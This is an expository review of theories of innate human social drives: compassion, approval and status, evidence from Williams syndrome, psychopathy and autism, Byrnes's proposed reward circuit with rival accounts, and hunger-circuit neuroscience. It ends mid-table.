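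People with an extra copy of the genes missing in Williams syndrome help show that this region matters for social behavior. Carolyn Mervis and colleagues reported in 2012 that 30 percent of children aged 4 to 12 with the duplication had a separation-anxiety disorder, compared with fewer than 5 percent of children with Williams syndrome or in the general population. Mouse pups with extra copies of one gene from the region, Gtf2i, also cried more when separated from their mothers. Fewer copies are therefore associated with ease among strangers, and more copies with distress at separation. It is not obvious what single drive would explain both effects. A stronger reward for company should make separation more distressing, but the children who most readily seek company are not the ones with high rates of separation anxiety.

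Mice with similar deletions are unusually sociable. In *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome*, they spent more time near another mouse than ordinary mice did. But *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (So, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no change in how such mice responded to others' distress. If this holds in people, wanting company and caring about others' distress are separate motives. Neither result shows that the mice would work for access to a companion.

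High sociability also occurs in Wiedemann–Steiner syndrome, which involves a gene on another chromosome. *Behavioral profiles and social relationships in Wiedemann–Steiner syndrome* draws on interviews with 25 parents. Almost all described their children as highly sociable, and many said the children had an intense desire for affection. A gene can affect a drive without containing the instructions for it.

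### Psychopathy and signs of distress

Ethologists had noticed that some animals stop attacking an opponent that shows submission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a similar violence inhibition mechanism, which responds to sad or frightened faces and to crying. In the style of the earlier spider program, it might read:

```
if another person shows distress:
    interrupt the current action
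    raise arousal
    subtract from reward
```

When a child hits a playmate, seeing the playmate's tears makes the child feel bad. After enough such episodes, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant by itself. Blair suggested that this mechanism is weak or missing in people with psychopathy. The proposal is attractive as a specification of an innate drive because a fixed circuit could plausibly detect its triggers, such as tears, and learning would explain the later aversion to hitting.

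Psychopathy is a personality disorder with two groups of traits: emotional and interpersonal deficits, and impulsive, antisocial behavior (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019, *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*). In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 men with psychopathy and 18 other men, and measured how much their palms sweated. The men with psychopathy sweated less than the others when they saw people in distress, but about as much when they saw threatening pictures. Similarly, *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites evidence that a sad face can stop children's aggression, and that adolescents with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking, usually show less empathy.

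Other tests have given the theory less support. Blair expected people without the mechanism to see little difference between harming someone and breaking a convention, such as talking in class, and he found this in a study of 20 men. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a stricter test with 109 prisoners in 2012, overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told the two apart. In the same year, Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled studies of emotion recognition and found that people with psychopathy had difficulty recognizing happiness and surprise as well as fear and sadness. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (Geurts, von Borries and colleagues, 2022) found that unpleasant cues in general restrained behavior less in offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies. Blair moved to a broader theory, partly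 because people with psychopathy also learn less from punishment unrelated to anyone's distress.

People with psychopathy may have an empathic response that is not automatic. In a 2013 brain-imaging study, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 offenders with psychopathy films of hands touching or hurting each other. Brain areas involved in feeling touch and pain responded less in these offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference mostly disappeared. An instruction would be unlikely to have this effect if the circuit were missing, so attention may be part of the problem.

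Blair's later theory assigns a large role to the amygdala, but S.M. is not callous even though hers is gone. She has never been convicted of a crime, though she has often been the victim of one. Her disease may have damaged her amygdala gradually, after she had already learned to dislike hurting people.

### Autism and social motivation

In 2012 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out the social motivation theory of autism. They proposed that autistic children find social contact less rewarding from early in life, attend to people less, and so get less practice at understanding them. Difficulty in reading other minds would then result from low social reward rather than cause it. *Reward processing differences in autism* (Unruh and Mosconi, 2026) reviews the evidence, including findings that some autistic toddlers turn less often to faces or to their own names by 12 months, and that autistic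 people tend to prefer pictures of objects to pictures of people.

These differences are real but moderate. In 2016, Meital Chita-Tegmark combined 38 eye-tracking articles and found that autistic people looked at social images less than non-autistic people did, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If we picked one autistic and one non-autistic person at random, the autistic person would look less about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Looking is also weak evidence of reward, as the newborn studies showed.

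Brain imaging has given mixed results. According to Unruh and Mosconi, a meta-analysis found that autistic people had weaker responses in the striatum while waiting for a social reward, but stronger ones there and in the amygdala while viewing it. Some experiments also found that autistic people learned more slowly from nonsocial rewards. When researchers used real touch instead of photographs, the autistic participants' responses were stronger in sensory areas but were not weaker in reward areas. *Functional Connectivity During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents* calls the theory controversial.

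Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar made the best-known objection in 2019. They examined four behaviors that people often take as signs of low social interest: avoiding eye contact, rarely pointing, making repetitive movements and echoing what others say. Each has other explanations. Many autistic people say that eye contact is overwhelming and that they listen better without it, and pointing requires a child to plan and control a movement. Jaswal and Akhtar also quoted autistic people who said they wanted friends and felt lonely. People who publish such accounts may not represent everyone with the diagnosis, but their testimony is direct evidence about motivation.

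The dispute has the same form as the problem of smiles and milk. Suppose that a child's willingness to join a group equals the pleasure of company minus the discomfort of noise and unpredictability. A child with a pleasure of 8 and a discomfort of 5 will have the same willingness, 3, as a child with a pleasure of 4 and a discomfort of 1. Halving the discomfort would distinguish them, because the first child's willingness would rise to 5.5 and the second's only to 3.5. We would therefore learn more about social reward from experiments that make social contact quieter and more predictable than from further studies of gaze.

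Autism and psychopathy show something close to a double dissociation between understanding other people and caring about them. In 2010, Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues tested 96 boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but said they cared less about victims of aggression. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking but said they cared about as much as the comparison group did. Although the study relied on the boys' own reports to measure caring, it is some of the best evidence that understanding others doesn't automatically lead to concern for them.

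Williams syndrome and autism make a less convincing pair. If they were opposite extremes of a single drive for social reward, hardly anyone should have both. But *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness* reports that about 7 to 12 percent of people with Williams syndrome also have an autism diagnosis. The rate among American eight-year-olds is only about 3 percent. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* explains that people with the syndrome may approach others eagerly but still have trouble understanding them, so some meet autism criteria related to communication.

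### From a diagnosis to a drive

Clinicians diagnose autism, psychopathy and conduct disorder from behavior, and similar behavior can have different causes. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Among children with serious antisocial behavior, genes accounted for about 80 percent of their difference from other children if they were also callous and unemotional, but about 30 percent if they were not. Both groups might receive the same diagnosis. A designer who took that diagnosis to mean that one drive was missing would be treating children with different problems as if they had the same problem.

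A trait that often accompanies a diagnosis can also be mistaken for part of it. Around half of autistic people have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying their own emotions. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received a painful shock. The response in the insula was weaker in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference in this response between the autistic and non-autistic groups.

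Learning makes adult behavior a less reliable guide to innate drives. Unruh and Mosconi describe a loop in which a child with limited working memory loses track of conversations, the conversations go badly, and the child comes to expect little from them. By adulthood, this person might score low on every measure of social motivation because they learned to place little value on company, despite having started with an ordinary innate reward for it. Learning could also amplify a small innate difference, if a baby who looks at faces slightly less has slightly fewer good experiences with people each day.

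One improvement is to measure how hard people will work for a particular social outcome, whatever their diagnosis. In 2017 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues asked volunteers to squeeze a handle to earn money for themselves or someone else. People were less willing to make a large effort for another person, and the least willing tended to have more psychopathic traits. This task is the human equivalent of a rat pressing a bar, and it could be extended to compare how hard people work to bring someone relief with how hard they work to earn that person's praise. Based on his account of compassion and approval, Byrnes expects the two to vary separately. Existing diagnoses do not measure either one.

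## Rival explanations of compassion and the wish for approval

Someone may hug a crying friend to make the friend feel better, to look kind, or just to stop the crying. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, proposes that feeling concern for someone in need gives us a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The traditional opposing view, which Batson illustrates with a line from La Rochefoucauld, is that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which we expect to gain.

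In 1981 Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks. The students could then offer to take her place. Some were free to leave if they declined, while others would have to keep watching. The researchers also led half the students to believe that Elaine was very like them, to increase their concern. Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64 percent took her place if they would otherwise have to watch, but only 18 percent did if they could leave. Most of them apparently wanted to avoid watching her suffer. Among students who thought she was like them, the figures were 82 and 91 percent, so being free to leave made no real difference. In 1986 a team that included Batson found that concern also increased offers of help when nobody would learn who had declined.

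These experiments are good evidence that people can want to relieve someone's suffering for its own sake, but they don't show which innate reward, if any, makes people want this. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "desire" for a learned concept that comes to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. If the brain issues a reward whenever a friend's suffering ends, a person will come to want the suffering to end, without thinking about the reward. Batson could therefore be right about people's goals even if every kind act brings the helper a reward.

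### How a fixed circuit could detect someone else's feelings

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes the "compassion/spite circuit" as a candidate for the reward rule. The difficulty is that the hypothalamus and brainstem receive signals about your own pain and pleasure but have no direct access to anyone else's.

Suppose you see your boss, Zoe, looking tense. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", and your attention turns to Zoe. The same signal briefly draws attention away from your own body. Normally the cortex's model of feelings has to match what your body is doing. For a fraction of a second it doesn't have to, so it settles on the feeling that best fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. The cortex now represents tension, but still only as an unlabeled pattern.

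A short-term predictor turns this pattern into a signal that a fixed circuit can use. It has learned from your own experience which patterns in the cortex accompany real tension in your body. It updates only while you are attending to your body, so other people's feelings can trigger it without changing what it has learned. If it signals tension while the conspecific signal is on, the brainstem can treat the tension as Zoe's.

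Byrnes thinks the brain also has a predictor that takes what you see as input and learns that meetings with Zoe are stressful for you. If she enjoys bullying you, this predictor would signal stress while the one trained on bodily feelings signals pleasure. The brainstem would then have separate signals for how the meeting feels to you and how Zoe seems to feel.

Byrnes concludes from this proposal that social drives can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The brainstem has innate signals for pain, pleasure and arousal, but none for saxophones. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your cortex can represent that, but a social drive can't respond to it directly. Byrnes also warns that "empathy" may overstate what happens, because you don't have to take Zoe's perspective. A learned association between her and a feeling would be enough.

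A simplified version of his diagram gives this rule:

reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy × the other person's pleasure

Arousal here is your momentary reaction to the person, which tracks how much the encounter seems to matter. The friend-or-enemy number is positive for people you feel are on your side and negative for people you hate. Suppose your arousal is 2 and the other person's displeasure is −0.6. If the person is a friend, at +0.5, your reward is 2 × 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.6, and you want the suffering to stop. If the person is an enemy, at −0.5, your reward is +0.6, and you enjoy it. If the person is a friendly neighbor, also at +0.5, who raises your arousal only to 0.5, the same displeasure gives you a reward of −0.15.

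Byrnes doesn't think the real rule is a simple product. He suspects that very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, which is what people mean by being overwhelmed. He is also unsure how the brain sets the friend-or-enemy number. One possibility is that people who are present when good things happen, such as getting food when you are hungry, drift toward "friend". This gap matters because a rule whose sign can change for unspecified reasons will fit almost any reaction to another person's suffering. Byrnes calls the specific circuit "oversimplified at best", but he is more confident about the predictors and detectors it uses.

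### How approval could come from the same circuit

Wanting Zoe to be happy is different from wanting Zoe to be happy with you. Byrnes argues that one circuit can produce both wishes because of when it is most active, so the second wish doesn't need another circuit with some way to detect whom Zoe is thinking about.

When Zoe looks you in the eye, an innate detector for eye contact raises your arousal, which makes the circuit respond strongly to whatever she seems to feel. She is almost certainly thinking about you at that moment. The same is true when she turns to face you or says "hey". Suppose a friend with a value of 0.5 shows a pleasure of 0.6. Your reward is 0.15 if you notice this from across the room with an arousal of 0.5, but 0.6 if the friend is looking at you and your arousal is 2. After thousands of such moments, you learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular, though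 no part of the circuit represents "pleased with me".

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes names four kinds of reward that come from this circuit. Sympathy Reward comes from the feelings of a friend who isn't thinking about you, and Approval Reward from the feelings of a friend who is. The equivalents for enemies are Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights. The names describe groups of situations, so a designer who copied the circuit would not have to program the four separately. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could do so much but says there could equally well have been "two or three or seven" circuits.

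*Social drives 2* (2025) traces much of social life to Approval Reward, including taking credit, avoiding blame, seeking admiration and following norms. Approval Reward can explain why norms differ so much between groups, since the circuit rewards whatever pleases the people who matter to you. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. On this account, people who rebel against the norms around them are usually following norms they got from somewhere else, such as a favorite film character.

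Approval can also be rewarding when nobody is present. If you realize an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, you feel good at once, although only your thoughts have changed. Byrnes explains this by placing the predictors upstream of the reward, so a thought about someone's approval can trigger a real, though weaker, reward. He suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, and that we call the resulting feeling pride. For example, when someone important to him praises one of his posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks he does so while dimly imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

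If a person finds a friend's suffering unpleasant, looking away brings relief as surely as helping does. Deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is really fine can also bring relief. Byrnes therefore thinks the puzzle is why people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate.

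He uses the same idea to explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem. Under the simplified rule, ending a friend's displeasure only raises the reward from −0.6 to 0. Any reward above 0 must come from another source, such as the friend's gratitude. If so, a bystander who sees someone else help should feel relief but not the extra pleasure.

Robert Hepach and colleagues (2023) found something similar in five-year-olds, measuring positive emotion by how upright a child stood. Two-year-olds stood equally tall whether they had helped an adult or watched someone else help. Five-year-olds stood taller when they had helped, and taller still if they had an audience. The results suggest that children are concerned for others first and later also become interested in credit. This is a slight problem for Byrnes's theory, because eye contact affects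 babies from birth, so his circuit should produce a wish for approval at least as early as sympathy. But the children may have needed time to learn that helping earns credit. Sara Valencia Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) found that two-year-olds already behave differently with a toy when an adult is watching and has shown what she likes.

### Why the two drives could vary separately

If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, we might expect people who have a lot of one to have a lot of the other. Byrnes has no data on this, but his impression is that the two vary somewhat independently, with some people caring mostly about being admired and others mostly about how other people feel.

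Byrnes's explanation is that people differ in what sets the circuit off. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who barely reacts to distant voices or people at the edge of her vision, but reliably reacts to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to want their approval much more than their general happiness. In someone whose arousal rises very easily, voices in the next room might set off the circuit, while eye contact might be so overwhelming that the person avoids it. Byrnes suggests that this is why many autistic people seem to care less about admiration than about others' feelings.

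Measuring the correlation between compassion and the wish for approval would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't tell us how many circuits produce them. If there is one circuit, a person's compassion might be g × a and their wish for approval g × b, where g is the circuit's overall strength, a is how much it fires when others are thinking about something else, and b is how much it fires when they are thinking about that person. If g, a and b vary independently and by similar proportions, the logarithms of the two drives will have a correlation of 0.5. If people with a high a tend to have a low b, as in Byrnes's two examples, the correlation could fall to zero. With two separate circuits, the correlation would be zero if nothing linked them, but it could also reach 0.5 if both depended on arousal.

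Byrnes's account more firmly predicts that people with very low arousal should have little of either drive, because arousal multiplies everything in the circuit. He thinks this is the root of one kind of sociopathy, and he uses it to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often try to win pity. Most people dislike looking pathetic, but someone with almost no Approval Reward has little reason to mind. He also guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal is lower than average, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked.

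One reader of *Social drives 2* reported feeling hardly any empathic concern but being extremely sensitive to other people's opinions. Byrnes replied that the concern might exist without the reader noticing it, or that other people's suffering might have been so painful that the reader learned to avoid feeling it. Either could be true, but if a drive that seems to be missing can always be explained as hidden, cases like this can't count against the theory.

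### Whose approval matters

We value praise from some people far more than praise from others. Byrnes first proposed that we want people's approval in proportion to how much we like or admire them. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how high the stakes feel when we deal with them. This follows from the circuit, in which arousal multiplies the reward, but he also supports it with everyday examples. Someone who only mildly admires their boss may still react strongly to the boss's approval. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but "basically couldn't care less" about a four-year-old who idolized him.

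This change shows that everyday evidence can lead a theorist to revise a reward rule. In June 2026 Byrnes added a notice to an older post, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it because little of it still seemed right to him.

The two rules are nevertheless hard to tell apart because admiration and high stakes usually go together. Admiring someone raises the stakes because they could crush your self-esteem or deprive you of company you enjoy. Byrnes also thinks arousal makes good things seem better, so a person who makes your heart race may seem more admirable. Neither of his examples separates the rules completely, since a nine-year-old presumably admires his parents more than he admires a four-year-old.

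The most useful cases are those in which either stakes or admiration is high, but not both. An examiner you think is a fool can still decide your career, while a retired teacher you revere may be calming to be around and have no influence on your life. The examiner's praise should feel better if stakes matter, and the teacher's should if admiration matters. An experimenter would have to make sure the examiner didn't seem like an enemy, because that would change the sign of the reward in Byrnes's rule.

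### A separate drive for status

The most obvious alternative is that people have one built-in drive to relieve others' suffering and another to gain status. University of Utah (2020) lecture slides summarize some of the evolutionary evidence for a status drive, from an analysis by Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi. In nonindustrial societies, high-status men had more children, and the effect was about the same whether status came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. According to the slides, status probably doesn't have this effect in modern industrial societies, where people use birth control and the law enforces monogamy. If people there still pursue status, they may value it for its own sake.

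In 2004 Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler reported that people in several countries gave up some expected money for a better chance of winning a contest whose only prize was public recognition. We would expect this if status were a reward. But adults have had decades to learn that recognition leads to good things, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the reward is innate.

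Byrnes used to hold a version of this view. In *Social status part 2/2* he proposed innate drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. He still thinks the drive to feel feared has its own circuit, which makes people seek dominance, but he no longer thinks the drive to feel admired has one. He describes a theory in which people always want prestige (status that others grant freely) and do everything else to get it. On that theory, you enjoy giving Zoe good news because she will think more highly of you in future. Byrnes thinks you enjoy it because she is happy with you now, and that her higher opinion is a side effect. He calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict roughly the same behavior.

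The theories look even more similar when we consider how a separate status drive would work. No fixed circuit could calculate someone's future standing in a group, so the drive would have to respond to signs of status, such as people looking at you with pleasure, moving out of your way or lowering their eyes. A drive that responded to pleased looks would be very close to Approval Reward. The remaining dispute would be whether it shares a circuit with compassion.

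### Status as a means of control

On Jacob Cannell's account, children learn to seek status because of their general drive for empowerment, with no innate interest in status or approval. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave empowerment a mathematical definition, as the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its own later observations. If every action has a certain result, this is simply

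empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can bring about)

Suppose a baby alone in a cot can bring about roughly 4 different outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If an attentive parent responds differently to each of its cries and gestures, the number of outcomes might rise to 32, or 5 bits. If the parent stops paying attention, the baby's empowerment falls back to 2 bits. An agent that wanted only empowerment would have good reason to keep its parents interested and pleased.

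Byrnes objected that a baby can't work any of this out. Cannell replied, in a response Byrnes included in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, that babies can't control their limbs at first either, and they learn to because of the same general signal. In his account, the signal applies equally to hidden facts about where an arm is and what a parent believes. Both affect what happens next, so the baby tries to control both.

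A 1972 experiment fits this explanation well. John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-old babies a mobile that turned whenever they pressed their heads against a pillow. The babies pressed more often, and their mothers reported that the babies smiled and cooed at the mobile. Babies whose mobiles moved regardless of what they did reacted much less. So babies seem to enjoy control, and will direct apparently social behavior at an object that provides it.

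This doesn't show that control is all babies want from people. In the same exchange with Cannell, Byrnes pointed out that a behavior can increase a person's power even if that isn't why they do it. People who are quick to take revenge may gain a reputation that protects them, but most of them act out of anger and have never thought about deterrence.

Cannell thinks compassion depends on some innate social instincts, which connect to a learned model of other people through proxy matching. He doesn't try to derive it from empowerment. Byrnes guesses that Cannell would expect about five innate social reactions, while Byrnes would expect about thirty. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about status-seeking.

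### Empathy by default

Beren Millidge, who writes about AI and neuroscience, goes further and argues that basic empathy needs no special mechanism. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) assumes, as Byrnes does, that the cortex learns from scratch and that rewards come from a separate source. An animal can't experience every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model that predicts how good a new situation will be from its similarity to familiar ones.

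"I am in pain" and "you are in pain" are similar situations. A brain that stored every concept separately for itself and for others would need at least twice the storage and experience. If the cortex instead uses mostly the same pattern for both, a reward model that has learned to assign negative value to one's own pain will tend to do the same for other people's pain. Millidge calls this a misgeneralization because none of the underlying rewards are about other people.

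The theory predicts that people feel more empathy for those who are more like them. People do tend to feel more for members of their own group, and more for mammals than for insects. The students who thought Elaine was like them were much more willing to take her place. Millidge expects some empathy in nearly all mammals and cites rats that give up food to avoid shocking another rat. He argues that psychopathy involves a generally faulty reward model, which would explain why people with psychopathy also often learn poorly from punishment.

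*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers a related explanation, in which humans came to model themselves with circuits that had evolved to model other apes. Signals about another person's emotions would then arrive in the same place as signals about one's own.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the similarity would soon stop mattering. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time. After one bite, the child forms a separate opinion of feta. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are also similar, but only the first fills my stomach. A brain that can tell the two situations apart will learn to value them separately, even if it uses many of the same neurons to represent them.

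Suppose a hug gives a baby a reward of 1, and seeing its mother hug Ahmed is similar enough that the baby's reward model predicts 0.6. The baby feels no hug, so the prediction is 0.6 too high. Repeated errors will shrink the prediction, just as a smile loses its learned value once milk stops following it. Byrnes accepts that a very young child may briefly enjoy someone else's hug because of this similarity. He also accepts that the overlap between concepts of oneself and others lasts, and the circuit he proposes depends on it. He denies only that the overlap can keep people motivated to help.

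Byrnes had already raised this objection in a comment on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy with exposure, as the theory would predict if errors slowly correct the reward model. He added that the brain may have a mechanism that takes the spillover signal, checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and supplies real reward or punishment accordingly. With this second point, Millidge largely gives up the claim that lasting compassion needs no special mechanism. His position also becomes close to that of Byrnes, whose circuit does the same thing and prevents the correction by stopping the predictor from learning when the feelings belong to someone else.

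A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that no extra circuit is needed if other people keep rewarding kindness. A child's comfort depends on how its family feels, and pleasant people are treated well nearly everywhere, so experience would keep confirming that others' happiness is good. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits when circumstances change, and that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' well-being while they still depend on it.

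Psychologists at USC Dornsife tested part of this idea. They found that people came to care more about someone whose joy had accompanied their own rewards, and that the effect continued after the rewards stopped. If the feeling were only a prediction of reward, it should have faded as the prediction failed, though perhaps not within one experiment. Byrnes could also explain the result, because people should come to see someone who coincides with good things as more of a friend, and so sympathize with them. The experiment does show that learning affects whom people care about, which is consistent with all these accounts.

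Newborns provide a more direct test of whether confusion between self and other causes empathy. Babies often cry when they hear another baby cry. If they did so because the sound resembled their own distress, a recording of their own crying should make them cry at least as much. In 1982 Grace Martin and Russell Clark found that calm newborns cried when they heard another newborn cry but hardly responded to recordings of themselves. This counts against the simplest version of empathy by default, although a newborn's response to crying may have little to do with adult compassion.

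### What each account predicts

None of these theorists has stated a prediction for every case, so some of the entries below are inferences from their accounts.

| Account | Infants | People isolated from others | Pride without an audience | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's single circuit | Pleased faces are most rewarding when they look at the baby | Imagined approval still brings some reward, and eye contact has its effect again on return | Common, because imagining approval is rewarding | Compassion and approval-seeking vary partly separately, and low arousal weakens both |
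| Separate drive for status | Little interest in status until the drive matures | The wish for status remains but goes unsatisfied | Weak, unless imagined status also triggers the drive | Compassion and status-seeking can vary independently |
| Cannell's empowerment drive | Babies enjoy controlling objects as well as people | Status-seeking fades, and returns once other people affect the person's options | Strong for useful skills and weak for secret good deeds | Status-seeking depends on how well it has worked |
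| Millidge's empathy by default | Spillover is strongest before babies learn how self and other differ | Someone alone from birth feels spillover on first meeting another person | No clear prediction | Empathy varies with how the reward model generalizes |

The column on isolation is the hardest to test, because raising a child in isolation would be unethical and isolation harms much more than social drives. In the early 1970s Stephen Suomi and Harry Harlow found that monkeys that had spent their first six months alone behaved almost normally after several months with younger, playful companions. Whatever makes monkeys social had survived isolation or could develop late, but each account can explain that.

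Pride seems more promising, and it counts somewhat against Cannell's explanation. People take pride in honesty that nobody knows about and that gains them nothing. A learned habit might persist for a while without reward, but such pride can last for decades. Byrnes attributes it to a faint visceral sense of being seen, which people have even when they are certain they won't get caught. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. A drive for prestige would need a similar extra assumption to explain private pride, so such pride doesn't help much in choosing between Byrnes's explanation and a separate status drive.

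### Disputes that behavior could settle

Behavior rules out the simplest versions of some accounts. Concern for someone makes people help more even in secret, so they don't help only to win approval. People can also enjoy an enemy's pain, which they wouldn't do if empathy were only spillover from their own feelings. An adequate account therefore needs a reward for others' welfare and a way to reverse it.

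Further experiments could test Cannell's explanation of status-seeking. Suppose a stranger praises you once, and you know that you will never meet again and that the stranger can't affect anything you care about. Empowerment gives you little reason to value the praise except habit. On Byrnes's account, the praise should still be rewarding, and more so if the stranger looks you in the eye. He also thinks people have an innate arousal response to tall people, because a tall person could win a fight. Praise from a tall stranger should then be slightly more rewarding, even when height makes no difference to what the stranger can do for you. Learning could explain much of this in adults, so a test with infants would be more informative. If a baby wants only control, it should work equally hard for a smiling face and a spinning mobile when it has equal control over both.

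Testing Byrnes's explanation against a separate status drive requires a case where approval can't improve anyone's standing. For example, a patient with severe amnesia may be delighted with a nurse and forget the nurse within minutes. Sympathy would make the nurse enjoy the patient's delight, whoever caused it. If the nurse enjoys the delight more when it is directed at the nurse, approval is rewarding even without a lasting gain in status. But a defender of the status drive could reply that the drive responds to signs of admiration whether or not the patient will remember the nurse.

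A reader of *Social drives 1* asked Byrnes to explain hard cases such as envying a friend's success, feeling compassion for a wounded enemy and feeling guilty about something nobody will discover. Byrnes answered each one, arguing for example that envy is frustrated craving and not a social drive, and that an enemy can feel like a friend for a moment if you attend to their pain. The reader found the answers sensible but felt that Byrnes was "adding more gears", and proposed several experiments. Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments will settle much.

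One proposed experiment would measure whether stage fright increases with the number of faces a speaker looks at. Byrnes replied that he could explain either result. If speakers who look at more faces are more frightened, he could say that the faces cause the fear, and if they are less frightened, he could say that the most frightened speakers look away. He added that an experiment is useful only when there are two plausible hypotheses, and that he usually struggles to find even one. There are several for status-seeking and compassion, but each can be adjusted to fit an unexpected result.

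The claim that compassion and approval share a circuit is harder to test from outside, but a drug that reduces arousal may offer a way. If arousal multiplies both rewards, the drug should make people work less hard both to relieve a friend's discomfort and to earn a friend's praise. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that most other drives, including hunger, don't depend on arousal this way, so people should work as hard for food as before. But in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he considers it more elegant if arousal magnifies everything good or bad, in which case people should work less hard for food too. An experiment could distinguish between these two versions, but it couldn't establish that there is only one circuit, because two neighboring circuits that both depended on arousal would respond to the drug in the same way.

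## What measuring circuits has added to behavioral accounts

Researchers described hunger, parental care, pair bonding and birdsong in detail before they could record from or control the cells involved, so these cases are a fair test of how much circuit measurements add. A designer could do without the measurements if they only showed where the brain carries out a rule already known from behavior. But if they corrected the rule, accounts of human social drives based on behavior alone may contain similar mistakes.

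### Hunger as a reward rule

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull argued that food is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea, called drive reduction, into a formula. The body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as blood sugar. The drive D is the distance from the set point, raised to a power, and the reward for a meal is the amount by which it lowers D:

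reward = D(before the meal) − D(after the meal)

Suppose D is the square of the shortage. A meal that supplies 5 units is worth 10² − 5² = 75 to an animal short of 10 units, but only 5² − 0² = 25 to an animal short of 5. The formula therefore explains why food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that discounts the future and maximizes this reward behaves as if it were minimizing its total discounted drive. Suppose the drive D equals the shortage, the shortage is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Eating now gives a reward of 10, and eating one step later gives 9. Suppose instead that eating gives no reward, but the animal receives a penalty of a tenth of its shortage at every step. Eating now then brings no penalty, and waiting one step brings a penalty of 1. Waiting is worse by 1 in both cases, so a hungry animal's settled behavior cannot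 show whether it is rewarded for relieving hunger or penalized for being hungry.

Behavioral experiments did raise problems for drive reduction. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats learned to run to saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Keramati and Gutkin can explain this by assuming that the brain estimates a food's benefit from its taste. But most psychologists moved to a theory in which hunger makes food more attractive instead of pushing the animal to escape an unpleasant state. According to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, ideas about unpleasant drives now appear only occasionally in research on reward.

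Drive-reduction theories resurfaced partly because of work on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active as an animal goes without food. Stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Nicholas Betley and colleagues tested whether mice like or dislike this stimulation. Well-fed mice came to avoid flavors and places paired with it. Hungry mice came to prefer flavors and places paired with silencing the same cells. The simplest interpretation is that the cells' activity is unpleasant and that animals learn to do whatever reduces it. Bradford Lowell, whose group studies the same cells, told Medical Xpress in *Scientists discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice* (2021) that this would explain why dieting is so hard, since dieters never escape the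 unpleasant signal.

### Hunger cells that fall silent before the meal

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) made AgRP neurons glow when active and measured the light through an optical fiber. When they gave hungry mice a pellet of chow, the neurons' activity fell within seconds, and on average 96 percent of the drop came before the first bite. On the standard view, these neurons tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood, so a meal should have quieted them gradually.

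| Mouse | What the researchers presented | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|---|
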